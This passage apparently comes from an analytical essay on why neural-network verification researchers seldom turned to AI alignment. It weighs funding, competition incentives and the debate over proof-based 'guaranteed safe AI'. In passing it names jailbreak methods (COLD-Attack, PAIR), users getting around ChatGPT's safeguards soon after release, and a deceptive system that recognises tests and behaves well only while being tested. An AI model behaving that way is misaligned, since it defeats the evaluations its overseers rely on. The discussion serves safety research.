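Several of these projects concern robots, cars or power systems. Only one of the summaries NSF published, for a project at UCLA and Illinois, mentions aligning AI with human values. The project's researchers plan to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate their output step by step. They list alignment as one of several expected benefits, along with helping to prevent bias and unexpected failures.

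Schmidt Sciences funded two central figures in verification. In 2022 it gave one of them, Zhang, now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a fellowship for proofs about systems used in aircraft, cars and medicine. The results include GenBaB and work on stable controllers, but also COLD-Attack, a method for writing jailbreaks.

The foundation also supports a Kochenderfer project on language models. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer*, he is building an automated system to evaluate them with adaptive stress testing, which searches for ways to make a system fail. Kochenderfer was one of the leaders behind Reluplex, but when he received money to study language models, he proposed testing them instead of proving things about them, which fits the technical explanations better than the financial one.

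Government programs are still changing. In 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (*DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). Granted AI, a company that tracks grants, put the awards at up to $2 million over two years. It also reported that DARPA and the National Science Foundation planned a program called AI Forge, with university grants of about $750,000 to $3 million. AI Forge's subjects include interpretability as well as robustness, so the program may help verification groups change direction.

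None of the alumni has publicly said that money decided their subject.

### What the field rewards

Cordeiro et al., who include Guy Katz, Haoze Wu and Johnson, write that the field has so far mainly prioritized efficient algorithms and tools. They wanted more attention to programming languages, not alignment, but this is still direct testimony from three insiders about what their colleagues valued.

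The competition rewards the same things, giving points for settling a stated property but none for discovering that it was the wrong property. The tools' developers also help choose the problems. Ladner and colleagues explain that a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, so a problem that most tools cannot read is unlikely to be included.

Competition time limits favor problems that a program can settle quickly. The regular track allowed 132.2 hours for 3,373 problems, an average of about 141 seconds each. A student could improve a splitting rule and see the result in that summer's ranking, but would have had nothing to enter after spending the same year trying to define deception.

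These rules could change, though, and anyone could propose a new kind of problem. In 2026 the extended track included four benchmarks that existed only in the new file format. The competition also began in 2020, after the founding laboratories had chosen their subjects, so it may have kept people on familiar problems but cannot be why they started on them.

Other incentives drew people away from verification. People at Meta and Anthropic used Wong's jailbreak method PAIR, which would help any academic career. Attacks on language models also have a simple score, the share of attempts that succeed. There is no equally simple score for whether a model has acquired an unintended goal, which may be one reason more alumni took up alignment in the loose sense than in the strict one.

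### Would proofs make advanced AI safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in detail for using formal methods against the largest risks from AI. Barrett is one of the paper's 17 authors, but the list includes none of the 21 junior authors from the founding laboratories.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

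Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well only during the test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

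The paper acknowledges that harm is hard to define and suggests using several specifications at once, or learning them. The world model is just as important, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong is δ. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most about 1%. Improving the proof would hardly change this, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model.

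Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build good enough models soon. He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Around half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

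Biology is Dickson's main example of a world too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed for such a simulation would be just as difficult. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

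Dickson makes two further objections. He expects AI to help with proofs well before it helps with models and specifications. He thinks help with those may come only from superintelligent systems, and by then it would be too late. He also asks how users could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over the internet. Companies would have to allow constant inspections, which he considers unlikely.

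Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He also wanted simpler guarantees than the ones Dickson criticized. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body, rather than having to predict whether the sequence was harmful. Engineers could prove that nobody could get around the check.

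Omohundro cited bridges as evidence that engineers can already build reliable things from mathematical models. An AI system could prove that its bridge followed every design rule. Another reader objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could make it fall while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that present rules would not stop such an opponent. He proposed searching through everything an opponent might do, using branch-and-bound to eliminate safe regions from the search.

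A third objection concerned a program's effects on other systems. A programmer can prove that a program has no security holes of its own, but it is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, because that proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

When a reader asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The reader called this a possible supplement to alignment, since a hostile AI could act outside the protected systems. An alumnus who found Omohundro convincing might have gone to work on secure chips.

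His forecast about theorem proving has held up well. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. By then Claude was proving security properties of public software libraries. This makes proofs much easier to produce, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Their main disagreement is still about models and specifications.

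Hatfield-Dodds is also skeptical. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proofs about the effects of DNA would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

This debate came too late to explain most of the alumni's choices, because Wong, Singh and others had chosen their next subjects before 2024. But it does show that a verification specialist who approached alignment would have found no agreement that proofs were useful there.

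Some people in verification had doubts about the danger itself. Johnson was not sure that AI would surpass human abilities in general during his lifetime. He did not foresee killer robots, and thought other problems were more likely to cause a dystopia. But he worried that AI could concentrate power in companies, governments or individuals. Johnson and Steffen published the interview in 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so he may think differently now.

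Zhang told Schmidt Sciences that verification is essential for aircraft and medical devices, but "an overkill" for recommending products. Although he was not comparing verification with alignment, a researcher who believes that proofs can prevent aircraft accidents has a good reason to keep working on verification, whatever they think about more distant risks.

### Which explanations have the most support?

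For each explanation, the table shows whether a researcher in the field has said something that supports it, and whether it would also have discouraged someone willing to give up proofs and learn new methods.

| Explanation | Support in researchers' own words | Applies to someone willing to change methods |
|---|---|---|
| Few AI researchers of any kind choose alignment | Not applicable | Yes |
| Nobody can write the specification | Yes, from several laboratories | No |
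| Language models are too large | Yes, including Huang | No |
| Other problems seem more important | Yes, from Johnson and indirectly from Zhang | Yes |
| The field rewards other work | In part | In part |
| Money went to other subjects | No | In part |

Few verification researchers took up alignment mostly because few researchers in any field did. Their background also helped them less than it might suggest, because alignment had no formal specification to check models against and the models were too large for their verifiers. Anyone who moved to alignment had to stop working on a verifier and compete with people who already knew the new subject.

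Other priorities come third because the only evidence is statements by two people, one of them a laboratory leader, and neither was explaining a decision about alignment. Incentives are fourth. The competition's rules are well documented, but their effect on anyone's choice is not. Money is last because, although it clearly shaped projects, funders worried about AI risk were also willing to pay for robustness.

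Specification and scale are difficult to separate because the systems whose desired behavior has no formula are usually also the largest, but two cases come close to isolating them. One of Stanford's properties for the small ACAS Xu networks was too strict, so a specification can fail even when scale is no obstacle. For a large language model, "give the same answer to these reworded questions" is fairly easy to formalize, but no verifier could prove it. Either problem is enough to prevent a useful proof. Much of the doubt about proofs for advanced AI comes from the same two problems, applied to the whole world instead of one network.

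Money and incentives also overlap. Johnson's university received DARPA money for autonomous vehicles, and he is a general chair of the competition, which has several benchmarks on vehicles and control. A student in such a group would find the same problems in the grant, the competition ranking and the published papers, and no public record could show which of the three mattered most.

Career records also cannot separate the effect of the base rate from that of self-selection. Students who already cared about alignment may have chosen other laboratories, which would leave few in verification who were likely to take it up. Asking the 21 junior authors whether they had ever considered alignment would be more informative than further study of their CVs.
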